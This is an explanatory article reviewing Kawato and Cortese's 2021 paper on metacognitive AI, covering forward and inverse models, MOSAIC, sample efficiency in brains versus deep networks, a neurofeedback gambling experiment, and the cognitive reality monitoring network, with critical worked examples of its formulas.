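# Kawato and Cortese's "From internal models toward metacognitive AI" (2021)

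## Internal models and MOSAIC, 1987 to 2012

*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) is a theoretical paper by Mitsuo Kawato and Aurelio Cortese, neuroscientists at the ATR research institute in Kyoto. It is about how people and animals learn very large problems from few examples. Kawato and Cortese suggest that part of the answer is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. They propose a network in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain's outer layer) that does this monitoring and that engineers might copy in AI. They posted a preprint on 27 September 2021, and the journal *Biological Cybernetics* published the paper on 22 October as one of its 60th-anniversary retrospectives, for which the editors had invited researchers to look back on their highly influential papers and say where the work might lead.

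Because of the invitation, Kawato and Cortese begin with the models of movement that Kawato had been developing since the 1980s, and they build their new model largely from parts of those earlier ones.

### Forward and inverse models

In this line of research, an internal model is a neural network in the brain that simulates part of the body or the outside world. *A Hierarchical Neural-Network Model for Control and Learning of Voluntary Movement* (Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki, 1987) gives the example of a thirsty person reaching for a glass of water on a table. The brain has to choose a path for the hand, convert that path into joint angles or muscle lengths, and send the muscles a command that produces it. A forward model takes a copy of the command and predicts the movement the arm will make. An inverse model does the reverse, computing the command from the desired movement. If both models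 are accurate, feeding the inverse model's command into the forward model gives back the desired movement.

The brain could in principle control movement by feedback alone, sensing where the hand is and correcting it, but feedback is too slow for fast movements. The loop from the limb through the cerebral cortex and back takes 40 to 60 milliseconds, by the figures that Kawato and colleagues cite, and a controller that corrects fast movements using information that old becomes unstable. In their account, this is why a beginner makes a new movement slowly. A forward model predicts errors, so the brain can correct them before sensory feedback arrives. An inverse model supplies a good command at the start.

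Forward models are easy to train because the brain can sense what the arm did and use the difference from the prediction as the error. Inverse models are harder to train. When a reach misses, a person can see that their hand is to the left of the glass, but no sensory signal specifies which muscle forces would have been right. Wolpert and Kawato (1998) point out in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control* that a brain that already had the correct command would not need an inverse model.

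Kawato's solution to this problem, feedback-error learning, starts from a crude feedback controller that the brain has before any learning. The controller compares the desired joint angles with the actual ones and issues a corrective torque (a turning force at the joint) in proportion to the difference. The arm receives the sum of this torque and the inverse model's torque. Because the corrective torque is a motor command and points in roughly the right direction, it can serve as the inverse model's error signal. Each connection in the network changes in proportion to its input multiplied by the feedback torque. As the inverse model improves, the arm stays closer to the desired path, the feedback controller has less to correct, and learning tapers off.

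Kawato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three joints. The inverse model's weights all began at zero, so at first the feedback controller supplied all the torque. After 20 minutes of practice on a single 30-second movement, the feedback torque had almost vanished, and the arm could follow a quite different movement that was about twice as fast. When the load in its grip increased suddenly from 1 to 3 kilograms, the error returned to its earlier level within five minutes. However, the method depends on the feedback controller for its crude teaching signal. With a weaker controller the weights diverged, and the network learned only when the researchers halved the speed of the practice movement. They had also built the network from the terms of the arm's own equation of motion, so it only had to learn the weights, though adding twenty unnecessary terms did not spoil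 the result.

The 1987 model placed both kinds of internal model in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and later experiments gave this some support. When a large visual scene moves, a monkey's eyes follow it by reflex. In *Using an Inverse Dynamics Representation to Reconstruct Temporal Firing Patterns of Purkinje-cells*, Gomi, Shidara and colleagues (1994) recorded the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex during this reflex and tried to reconstruct their firing as a weighted sum of the eye's acceleration, velocity and position. An inverse model of the eye should produce a signal of this form, since the command has to overcome the eye's inertia, friction and elasticity. The formula reconstructed 109 of 232 firing patterns well, across 30 cells. This is slightly under half, and an eye is much simpler to move than an arm. In a 1998 review, Wolpert, Miall and Kawato argued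 that the cerebellum also makes predictions with a forward model.

The human evidence came from brain scans of people learning to use a new tool. Wolpert and Kawato describe an experiment by Imamizu and colleagues in which spots in the cerebellum stayed active even after the learners' errors had fallen to baseline. The activity therefore did not merely reflect errors, and the natural interpretation is that the learners had acquired a model of the tool. Wolpert and Kawato concede that the scans could not show whether this model was forward or inverse.

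### From movement to vision

In 1993 Kawato and colleagues applied the same pair of models to vision. Vision is also an inverse problem, because the brain has to recover the surfaces, shapes and light sources in a scene from the image they produce on the retina. Complicated inverse problems usually take many rounds of computation to solve, yet people take in a scene within a fraction of a second.

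Lower visual areas of the cortex hold something close to the raw image, and higher areas represent the scene more abstractly. In the proposed solution, the feedforward connections from lower to higher areas act as an inverse model and estimate the scene in a single pass. The feedback connections run from higher to lower areas and act as a forward model, reconstructing the image that the estimated scene would produce. Any difference between the reconstruction and the real image goes up through the inverse model again and corrects the estimate. The first estimate is therefore fast, and a few more rounds make it accurate. Kawato, Inui and colleagues had already outlined this wiring in *Computational Theory and Neural Network Models of Interaction Between Visual Cortical Areas*.

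The upward path is now called an inference model and the downward path a generative model. Kawato and Cortese regard the scheme as what neuroscientists later named predictive coding. It is useful to them because it makes perception and action the same kind of computation with the directions swapped, since the inverse model runs up from the senses in vision and down from the intention to the muscles in movement.

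### Choosing among many models

The arm behaves differently with every object in the hand, so a single model of it is not enough. One controller for all objects would have to be enormously complex or relearn whenever the object changed, making large errors in the meantime. Wolpert and Kawato preferred many small controllers, each for one or a few contexts. Even 32 inverse models, each either on or off, allow more than four billion combinations, enough for a new behaviour every second of a lifetime.

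A controller with several internal models needs a way to select the right ones. Machine learning already had a general scheme for this, the mixture of experts, which Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced in 1991. Several expert networks work on the same problem, and a gating network uses the input to set how much each expert contributes. All the networks train together, so that each expert comes to specialise in one region of the inputs. In 1993 Gomi and Kawato combined this scheme with feedback-error learning to control an arm that handled different objects. It worked, but with difficulty, and they had to choose many parameters carefully. Wolpert and Kawato attributed the difficulty to the gating network, which had to divide a vast space of situations along very complicated boundaries. They called this a "formidable and hopeless task" for any real-world problem.

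Their replacement, which they later named MOSAIC (for "modular selection and identification for control"), uses forward models to choose which inverse model should control the movement. An error in the movement, such as a carton of milk shooting upward, shows that the current inverse model is wrong. It doesn't show which other one would be right, because an inverse model that is not in use has no performance to assess. But every forward model can take a copy of the same command and predict the result, whichever inverse model issued the command, and the best prediction identifies the context. MOSAIC therefore pairs each inverse model with a forward model, and each pair is a module.

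The responsibility signal is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a module suits the present situation. It combines two sources of information. Before the movement, a small network in each module estimates a prior from sensory cues; it can learn, for instance, that metallic-looking objects tend to be heavy. Once the movement is under way, the forward model's prediction error gives a likelihood, which is high when the error is small. Wolpert and Kawato multiply the two and then normalise, so that the responsibilities of all modules add up to 1:

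responsibilityᵢ = (priorᵢ × likelihoodᵢ) / Σⱼ (priorⱼ × likelihoodⱼ)

likelihoodᵢ = exp(−errorᵢ² / σ²)

Here *i* is the module in question, the sum runs over all modules *j*, and σ sets how strongly an error counts against a module. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose someone lifts a milk carton that looks full but is empty, and has two modules, one for each case. With invented numbers, the carton's appearance gives priors of 0.8 for full and 0.2 for empty. Given the command sent to the arm, the "full" forward model predicts that the hand will rise 2 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, and the "empty" model predicts 4. The hand rises 4. With σ at 1 centimetre, the calculation runs as follows.

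| Module | Prior | Prediction error | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full carton | 0.8 | 2 cm | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| Empty carton | 0.2 | 0 cm | 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 |

The responsibilities then weight the commands. If the "full" inverse model outputs 15 newtons of lift and the "empty" one 2, the arm's lift starts at 12.4 newtons (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2) and falls to about 2.9 after a tenth of a second. The responsibilities also weight learning. The "empty" module's two models learn from error signals scaled to 93 per cent, and the "full" module's from signals scaled to 7 per cent, so a run of empty cartons does little damage to the skill of lifting full ones. For the inverse models, the error signal is again the feedback controller's command.

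Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato ran the first simulations in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (2001). A simulated hand had to follow a set path while holding an object that changed every five seconds. The three objects had masses of 1, 5 and 8 kilograms and differed in damping and springiness. At first the three modules performed equally poorly, and each took about a third of the responsibility. Over 200 trials, each module came to specialize in one object, and the forward models' final estimates of the masses were within 0.01 kilograms of the true values. The researchers then gave each object a visual shape and, after training, paired the light object's shape with the heavy object. The "light" module switched on before the movement, and the "heavy" module took over soon after the movement began.

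Another test used an object that none of the modules had been trained on. Four trained modules shared the responsibility in proportions of 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, close to the mixture of the four known objects that would reproduce the new one exactly (0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30), and control was about as good as with familiar objects. Haruno and colleagues expected poorer results for objects outside the range of the known ones. They also found MOSAIC clearly better on the three-object task than the 1993 system with its single gating network, although MOSAIC had fewer weights to adjust. The selection rule worked in these tests, but the problems were small, with linear networks and, in the three-object test, exactly as many modules as objects. The tests do not establish how well the rule would work with thousands of modules.

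### Rewards, and the limit of the older models

MOSAIC's inverse models need a desired movement as a target, but many tasks provide only a reward for success. In 2002, Doya, Kawato and colleagues published a reinforcement-learning version in which the controllers learn from reward by trial and error. Sugimoto and colleagues developed it further in 2012. According to Kawato and Cortese, this version still selects modules using only the forward models' predictions, so how well a module predicts reward does not affect the selection.

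Kawato and Cortese see another weakness in all these models. The mixture of experts has to compare each expert's output with a teaching signal, and MOSAIC has to compare each prediction with the actual state of the world. When a module predicts the position of the hand, the senses supply the hand's actual position. But a module many levels higher in the brain's hierarchy represents abstractions, such as what kind of object this is or what task is under way, which no sense organ measures. Kawato and Cortese think selecting modules by such comparisons may work in a shallow hierarchy but would be "practically impossible" in a deep one.

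They give no proof or simulation for this, and Haruno and colleagues had already sketched a layered MOSAIC in 2001. There, a higher layer receives the responsibility signals of the layer below and sends priors back, though the lowest layer still selects modules by comparing their predictions with sensory input. The 2021 model drops this sensory comparison at every level and selects a module by how closely the module's forward and inverse models agree and how well it predicts reward.

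## Learning from few examples: the contrast with deep learning and the 2020 experiment

Choosing a module solves only part of the brain's problem, because the module also has to learn its task. By a classical calculation, networks as large as those in the brain should need far more practice than any animal gets. Kawato and Cortese start from an estimate of generalisation error, the error that a trained system makes on data it has not seen before:

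e = d / (2n)

Here *d* is the system's degrees of freedom, roughly its number of adjustable parameters, and *n* is the number of training samples. To reduce the error to 0.05, a system with 100 parameters needs 1,000 samples, and one with 10⁹ parameters needs 10¹⁰.

A microzone, a small functional unit of the cerebellar cortex, has at least 10⁹ modifiable synapses. At one sample a second, collecting one sample per synapse would take more than 30 years, and the formula would still give an error of 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take over 300 years. Yet animals learn new movements within a few hundred trials, and some learn to avoid a toxic food after a single meal. Kawato and Cortese give less weight to the food example because telling two stimuli apart is a much smaller problem than learning how a body moves.

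But the formula is a poor guide to neural networks. Kawato and Cortese take it from a 2009 book by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, whose own result is more general. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), the error in Watanabe's theory is λ/n, and λ equals d/2 only for "regular" models, in which different parameter settings always produce different behaviour. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, which makes λ smaller. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives a simple example with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an error of a²b². The error is zero when either parameter is zero, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1, so the model learns about as fast as a regular model with one parameter.

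The theory also describes the limit of very many samples, and its "error" is a distance between probability distributions, not a share of wrong answers. Cortese, De Martino and Kawato made an earlier version of the argument in *The neural and cognitive architecture for learning from a small sample* (2018), where they divided 10¹¹ neurons by 100 samples and got an error of 10⁹. This number means little because the formula does not apply to so few samples.

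Kawato and Cortese concede that the formulas hold only asymptotically and that newer theory, prompted by the success of deep learning, puts a "much weaker constraint" on the number of samples. They cite theory by Taiji Suzuki, who in an earlier version, *Fast learning rate of deep learning via a kernel perspective* (2017), bounded the error using an effective number of degrees of freedom for each layer. Each pattern of activity in the layer adds nearly one to this number if it matters a lot and nearly zero if it hardly matters. Kawato and Cortese then appeal to common sense, which they think suggests that a machine with hundreds of thousands of parameters needs hundreds of thousands of samples. Their case therefore depends less on the formulas than on how much data artificial networks need in practice.

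### How much data deep networks need

Kawato and Cortese propose building their own model out of deep networks, but they object to the number of training samples such networks need. In 2018 Cortese, De Martino and Kawato put that number at tens or hundreds of millions. In the 2021 lecture *脳が少数サンプルから学習する仕組み* ("How the brain learns from small samples"), Kawato gave the example of humanoid robots. They are hard to simulate and they break when they fall, so nobody can run as many trials as a deep network would need.

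More recent figures are available for language. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) generously estimates that a person hears and reads 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in ten years. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts a child's exposure by age 13 at 100 million to 1 billion words. According to *HRM-Text* (2026), some language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters train on as many as 36 trillion tokens. That is about 26,000 times the ten-year estimate. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) still describes such models as "substantially less data-efficient than humans".

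The gap is narrowing. *HRM-Text* describes a one-billion-parameter model whose design is loosely based on brain circuits that work at different speeds. After training on 40 billion tokens, it performed about as well as some of those larger models. That is still nearly 30 times a person's ten-year exposure, and the training text consisted entirely of instructions paired with responses, which is very different from what a child hears. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a method that matched the performance of a standard recipe with 5.17 times less data, partly by using larger networks. With the amount of text fixed and enough regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small), adding parameters steadily lowered the error. In his lecture, Kawato had drawn the opposite conclusion from the formula, that reducing *d* is the only way to learn from few samples.

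A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists three English words with their French translations, followed by "cheese", which the model should complete with "fromage". Researchers had described this ability in GPT-3 in 2020, a year before Kawato and Cortese's paper. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* describes learning from the prompt as much more efficient than the original training, but still substantially less efficient than human learning. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on 1,899 tasks that required new knowledge from supplied documents. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent, but that model is now old.

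The complaint that deep learning needs many examples still holds for networks trained from scratch. It is much weaker for a trained network facing a new task, and an adult learning to use an unfamiliar tool is surely more like the trained network. Earlier learning may therefore explain much of what Kawato and Cortese attribute to the brain's architecture.

### Modules, fewer dimensions and metacognition

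Kawato and Cortese discuss three ways a brain could learn from few samples. It can divide a problem among modules, as in MOSAIC, and among levels of a hierarchy, where upper levels plan with coarse descriptions and lower levels each handle a small region of the task. It can reduce the number of dimensions by learning only about the features that matter. It can also use metacognition, and perhaps consciousness, to identify those features.

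Cortese and colleagues proposed a possible mechanism in 2018. Loops of neurons connect the cortex to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. The basal ganglia also compute reward prediction errors, the differences between received and expected rewards. At the start of a new task, many loops are active at once, each carrying a different representation of the situation. The loops compete, and the one whose representation best predicts reward suppresses the others. A sense of certainty or uncertainty about each representation could speed up this selection by indicating which ones are relevant. The brain would then be learning by trial and error about only a few variables, which is a far smaller problem.

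In machine learning, Yoshua Bengio's *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) proposed a parallel idea, an agent with a very large internal representation from which an attention mechanism picks a handful of elements as the "conscious state". Training would favour representations in which a few elements are enough to make a true or useful statement. For example, it is easy to predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table and very hard to predict where each block will land. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open how the attention mechanism would learn to pick useful elements, beyond suggesting that the agent's reward should eventually guide it.

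### Gambling on a hidden brain state

People bring a lot of inherited and acquired knowledge to most tasks. A foal can stand soon after birth, so its motor circuits must be largely inherited, and nobody can say how much inheritance helps a person learn a new tool. Kawato and Cortese therefore rely on an experiment intended to make such knowledge useless. In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (2020), Cortese, Lau and Kawato had people place bets whose odds depended on their own brain activity.

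The experiment adapts decoded neurofeedback. Participants lie in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue (voxels) as an indirect measure of neural activity. Researchers first train a decoder, a program that recognises the activity pattern for, say, a particular colour. In later sessions the decoder runs in real time, and participants earn more when their activity matches the pattern more closely. They learn to produce the pattern without seeing the colour, and usually without knowing what the pattern represents. Cortese and colleagues instead used the pattern to determine which of two bets was better, and did not pay participants for producing it.

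Eighteen people completed the experiment. About a week before the main task, they watched moving dots in the scanner, judged whether the dots were going left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers used each person's scans to train a decoder to distinguish "left" from "right", using activity in the visual cortex for nine people and the prefrontal cortex for the other nine. Kawato and Cortese later wrote that the decoding used about 200 voxels. The original paper gives averages of 80 in the visual cortex and 63 in the prefrontal cortex, out of several thousand available.

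Each trial of the main task began with a blank screen for six seconds, and the decoder classified the brain activity during this time as "left" or "right". Participants then watched dots moving at random for eight seconds, reported which way the dots seemed to move, rated their confidence and chose option A or B. In one brain state, A had an 80 per cent chance of paying 30 yen and B had a 20 per cent chance. In the other state, B had the better odds. The researchers told participants only to try to earn as much as possible.

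| Day | Average number of trials | Better option chosen | Compared with chance (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 52.4% | not significant (p = 0.14) |
| 2 | 134 | 53.9% | significant (p = 0.003) |
| 3 | 126 | 71.2% | significant (p < 0.001) |

The evidence for unconscious learning comes from the first two days, mainly the second, when participants on average picked the better option on about five more of their 134 trials than they would have by guessing, which gave them about three extra wins, or 90 yen. The jump on the third day is not evidence of unconscious learning, because the dots then began to move in the decoded direction, faintly at first and then plainly, and 16 of the 18 participants worked out the rule.

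The participants probably learned something, though not much. Their improvement from day 1 to day 2 was not significant (p = 0.12). On day 2, however, they did better than they would have by simply repeating every winning choice and switching after every loss, and for 14 of the 18, a learning model that tracked the hidden state (with some noise) fitted their choices better than one that ignored it.

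### Confidence and learning

Kawato and Cortese cite three results as evidence that metacognition helped. The first is a correlation across people. In the session a week earlier, Cortese and colleagues had measured how well each person's confidence tracked the accuracy of their judgements, and those who scored higher gambled better on the first two days (r = 0.56, p = 0.017). With 18 people the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.81.

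Across trials on day 2, the rate of better choices also rose by about 5 percentage points with each step up the four-point confidence scale, and reward prediction errors were smaller when confidence was high. Neither relationship was present on day 1. In a simpler comparison of high- and low-confidence trials, the day 2 link with prediction errors held only for people whose decoder used prefrontal cortex activity.

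The last result, from the scans, is the weakest of the three. The researchers decoded confidence from the prefrontal cortex and the size of the reward prediction error from the basal ganglia, and the two became more closely linked over the three days. But the decoder for prediction errors was right only 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and the researchers had trained it on data from day 3. By then participants could see the cue, which alone could have made them more confident and less often surprised.

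### How large was the problem?

Kawato and Cortese write that the study "clearly demonstrated that humans can learn gigantic problems" from small samples, without help from genetic information. They equate the problem with about 10,000 voxels and possibly 10¹⁴ synapses, while Kawato's lecture put its size on the order of 10¹⁰. These numbers measure the brain and its scans. Once participants had found the right state, they had to learn four numbers, the values of two actions in each of two states.

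The hard part of the task was finding the state. Cortese and colleagues accept that the task could be called simple "in principle", but reply that participants did not know which brain region, which voxels or which moment mattered. This is a fair reply, but the results do not show that anyone found the decoder's pattern. An internal signal that agreed with the decoder on just 54 per cent of trials would have been enough to produce the day 2 score, and such a rough signal may be much easier to find than a particular set of 80 voxels.

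Prior knowledge also probably helped. The decoder separated leftward from rightward motion, a distinction that the visual system makes without any training, and participants had to judge left or right on every trial. Participants who judged the direction better also tended to gamble better, though not significantly (p = 0.09). However, the direction judgements overall were no better than chance, and the gambling choices were significantly more accurate.

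Kawato and Cortese also see dimension reduction in the scans. In their 2021 model, the responsibility signals cause this reduction. They write that the brain areas correlated with reward prediction error covered the whole brain on day 1 and then shrank quickly to a few regions. In the original analysis, the activity was widespread on the first two days and narrowed only on day 3. Cortese and colleagues say the change in the task could explain the narrowing.

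The experiment did not manipulate confidence, so the links with confidence are correlations. Confidence may help the brain find the state, or people may become more confident once they have partly found it. Cortese and colleagues favour the first explanation, because they measured metacognition a week before the gambling and because confidence did not depend on whether the previous trial had paid. They also report that a large prediction error seemed to have a mild effect on confidence in the next trial, which suggests that learning has some influence on confidence too.

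If confidence does help, it could do so in several ways. In the review *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning*, Cortese (2022) suggests that low confidence could make learners revise their estimates faster or explore more. Learners who are unsure which state they are in could also apply what they learn from a reward to several similar states. Cortese thinks that telling these possibilities apart will take both experiments that vary the conditions of learning and simulations of models with and without each influence.

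## The 2021 model: the cognitive reality monitoring network

If confidence helps people learn, some mechanism in the brain must link a person's confidence in a representation to how much they learn with it. Kawato and Cortese propose that a single number, the responsibility signal, determines both. They take this signal from MOSAIC but compute it differently. In their model, a cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN) in the prefrontal cortex calculates a responsibility for every module in the cortex. Modules with a high responsibility influence perception and action more, and they learn more.

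### Two estimates in every module

The modules form a grid. Each belongs to one modality, such as vision, touch or movement, and to one level between raw signals and abstract ideas. In vision, an area receives one estimate from the inverse model below it and another from the forward model above it. For example, in an area that represents edges, the estimate from below may indicate a vertical edge at some spot in the image. If higher areas represent the object as a door, the estimate from above may also indicate a vertical edge there. The mismatch is the distance between the two estimates, which is small in this case.

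In movement, the directions are reversed. Each level's command is the goal for the level below, so "pick up the cup" becomes a path for the hand and then a set of joint angles. The forward models work upward, and the mismatch is the difference between the desired state and the predicted state.

Kawato and Cortese assume that when an accurate pair of models is used in the right situation, the two models undo each other exactly and the mismatch is zero. A large mismatch can mean that at least one model is inaccurate or that the module is irrelevant to the task, such as a module for foot movements when the task is to move the eyes. The comparison takes place inside the module, rather than with the outside world as in MOSAIC, so it works even for abstract representations.

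The drawback is that two models can agree without being right. Kawato and Cortese give the example of an animal that has to tell prey from predators by smell in total darkness, and they expect its visual modules to have large mismatches. But if the visual input indicates darkness and the higher areas predict darkness, the two estimates match. The visual modules would then score well on mismatch alone, even though they are useless for the task.

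### Reward and responsibility

Reward could correct this. Each module has its own loop with the basal ganglia, which use the module's representation to predict reward. A brain with 10,000 representations would run 10,000 of these learning processes in parallel, each with its own reward prediction error. Kawato and Cortese add this error to the mismatch, and call the result the cognitive prediction error, *e*:

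e² = mismatch² + w × (reward prediction error)²

The weight *w* sets how much reward counts. A softmax, a function that converts a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, then gives each module a likelihood:

Lᵢ = exp(−eᵢ² / σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ² / σ²)

Here *i* is one module, the sum runs over all modules at all levels, and σ sets how strongly an error counts, as in MOSAIC. At the lower levels of the hierarchy, a module's responsibility, λ, is simply its likelihood. At the higher levels it is the likelihood multiplied by a prior:

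λᵢ = priorᵢ × Lᵢ

Suppose someone is learning to pick sweet fruit at a market, where colour is a good guide to sweetness and shape is not. The table uses invented errors for three modules, with *w* = 1, σ² = 0.5 and no prior.

| Module | Mismatch² | Reward prediction error² | e² | exp(−e²/σ²) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.84 |
| Shape | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
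| Sound | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The shopper sees shape almost as clearly as colour, so mismatch alone would give colour 0.50 and shape 0.45. The reward term raises colour to 0.84, and most of the learning then happens in the colour module. In this way the model reduces the problem to a few dimensions.

The prior is a quick guess at the responsibilities. A network learns to produce it from high-level representations alone, using the responsibilities as the teaching signal. After enough visits to a fruit stall, the brain could favour the colour module on seeing the stall, before working out any mismatches. Because the prefrontal cortex receives only a coarse summary of what each module represents, Kawato and Cortese compare the prefrontal network to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it.

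### Metacognition and consciousness

Kawato and Cortese define metacognition by the responsibility of a single module. When one module's responsibility is much larger than the others', the prefrontal cortex selects that module, and the person has metacognition of the process it carries out. Consciousness depends on how the responsibility is spread over all the modules, which they measure by its entropy:

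S = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

For the shopper, *S* is about 0.49. Its maximum with three modules is 1.10, when all three have the same responsibility. Kawato and Cortese say that at low entropy a person is conscious of whatever the dominant modules represent, in this case the colour of the fruit, but at high entropy the person is not conscious of any of it. They give no threshold between low and high entropy.

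They offer this as a possible model of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, because low entropy is a sign that representations at several levels of the hierarchy agree. The definitions also separate metacognition from consciousness. For example, a module with moderate responsibility might give someone a rough sense of being right while the entropy was still too high for awareness.

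Kawato and Cortese add that people can have metacognition of several processes at once, as long as the responsibilities are large. However, the responsibilities sum to at most 1, so only one can be above a half.

### Entropy in place of a discriminator

The term "reality monitoring" in the network's name comes from the work of Hakwan Lau, a co-author of the 2020 experiment. Neurons often fire when nothing in the outside world corresponds to their activity. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, lists random noise, things a person is holding in memory, and things they expect but have not yet seen as examples. Lau's theory is that a mechanism in the brain separates this activity from reliable perception, and that people consciously perceive something only when the mechanism marks the signal as reliable. Michel suggests that the mechanism could use several cues, such as how far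 the activity rises above the usual noise and whether it changes with the person's intentions.

The psychologist Samuel Gershman compared this mechanism to part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) still uses the comparison, likening the generator to a forger and the discriminator to a connoisseur. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019), Gershman proposed that sensory areas may act as the generator and an area near the front of the prefrontal cortex as the discriminator, with conscious experience consisting of whatever the discriminator accepts as real.

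Gershman illustrates this with bathroom wallpaper. People feel that they see the pattern sharply even at the edge of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail. They do not feel that they see the wallpaper behind their heads, though they may be just as sure that it is there. According to Gershman, the brain simulates the edge of vision well enough for the simulation to pass as real, but not the wall behind them.

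Kawato and Cortese object that a discriminator needs labels showing which of its training examples are real. They argue that in the brain, supplying these labels would require a homunculus, an inner observer who already knows the answer. They replace the discriminator with entropy, which comes from mismatches and reward prediction errors and needs no labels. Low entropy indicates "real" and high entropy indicates "artificial".

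The objection has some force, and Gershman leaves open how neurons could carry out this kind of training. But in an artificial GAN the labels are available automatically, because each example's label depends only on whether the generator produced it. The brain may have a similar record of which activity it started itself, and Michel's cue about intentions relies on something like that.

Entropy also doesn't quite do the discriminator's job of identifying where a representation came from, because it measures how far one module dominates the others. A person who vividly imagines a face is conscious of it, which in this model requires low entropy, yet usually knows that no face is there. The lowest visual areas would still show a mismatch because the eyes are not supplying a face. The brain could use this mismatch as a clue, but entropy alone would not reveal it.

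### Fitting the model to experiments

Kawato and Cortese say that the model "basically reproduces" the results of the 2020 gambling experiment. They ran no simulation, so they mean that their verbal description of the model agrees with the results. The links between confidence and learning in the experiment fit the model because the same responsibilities support both metacognition and learning, and a small reward error raises a module's responsibility.

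But the model did not predict these links. Kawato and Cortese write that the link between confidence and reward errors motivated their account of metacognition and consciousness, so the model was bound to fit it. Even so, the timing is awkward for the model, because participants rated their confidence before they learned whether they had won. The rating could not depend on that trial's reward error and would have to depend on errors from earlier trials, which had only a mild effect.

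The participants were also unaware of the brain state that decided their odds. Kawato and Cortese explain this as the middling case, in which the relevant module had enough responsibility for some metacognition but not enough for consciousness. They say that participants could tell when they had judged the state correctly, but on day 2, the last day without a visible cue, accuracy rose with confidence only as a trend (p = 0.078). Cortese and colleagues found better evidence in the decoder results, where confidence was higher when the activity pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary and so belonged more clearly to one state or the other.

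In ordinary decoded neurofeedback, participants learn to produce a pattern of brain activity that changes their later behaviour, though they remain unaware of what it represents. Kawato and Cortese attribute this unawareness to the pattern's isolation. If the pattern represents a colour, for example, nothing on the screen shows that colour, so the levels above and below the target area do not supply matching signals. This large mismatch makes the responsibility small, so the pattern stays out of consciousness however strong it is.

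This explains the unawareness but makes the change in behaviour harder to understand. Responsibility also controls how much a module acts and learns, so a module with too little responsibility for consciousness should have little effect on behaviour, though small effects might add up over many trials. Some information may also bypass the network. Cortese and Kawato (2024) suggest in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* that one visual pathway can reach the brain's motor areas without passing through the prefrontal cortex.

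Their explanation of blindsight is similar. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they can guess well above chance what is there. Kawato and Cortese suggest that the signals coming up from the damaged area are too weak for high-level representations to form, so no signals come back down. The mismatch is therefore large and the person is unaware of the object, though the weak signals can still guide a guess. Yet the difference between a weak upward signal and an absent downward one should be small, so the explanation needs a further rule for modules that receive almost no input.

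In Michel's rival account, the damage reduces both the signal and the background noise, but the brain's reality monitor is still calibrated to the old, higher noise level and so rejects real signals as unreliable. Michel also cites experiments in which blindsight patients bet poorly on their correct guesses, and argues from these and other results that explicit metacognition works only for conscious perception. The CRMN can explain the poor betting if the relevant module has a very low responsibility, and the 2020 result if that responsibility is slightly higher. But the model specifies no threshold, so either result would have been hard to predict in advance.

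Mental imagery is harder to explain. Its signals come only from higher levels, so the mismatch should be large, yet most people are conscious of what they imagine. Kawato and Cortese suggest that signals circulating between forward and inverse models at the middle levels can bring the two estimates into agreement. This circulation may be weaker in people with aphantasia, who lack conscious mental images. The idea could be tested by checking whether the strength of the circulation predicts how vivid a person's imagery is.

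The model also explains the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own movements. Watching a video of a moving arm produces much the same activity in some motor areas as moving one's own arm. But the viewer does not intend to move, so the desired and predicted states disagree in the motor modules, while the estimates in the visual modules agree. The viewer is therefore aware of the movement without feeling that they made it.

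### Problems in the formulas

Putting numbers into the equations reveals other difficulties. The calculations below are not from Kawato and Cortese's paper. They use σ² = 0.5, as before, and no prior unless stated.

Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that every module is unsuitable. In 2024 Cortese and Kawato repeated that a large mismatch leads to small responsibilities and so to high entropy. But a softmax depends only on the differences between errors, so adding 10 to every squared error changes neither the responsibilities nor their entropy.

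| Squared errors of three modules | Responsibilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 2 (one suitable module) | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 10, 12, 12 (all unsuitable) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (all suitable) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

If every module fails but one fails slightly less badly than the others, the entropy is lower than in the market example, so the person should be clearly conscious of a representation that fits nothing. If all three modules work perfectly, the entropy is at its maximum.

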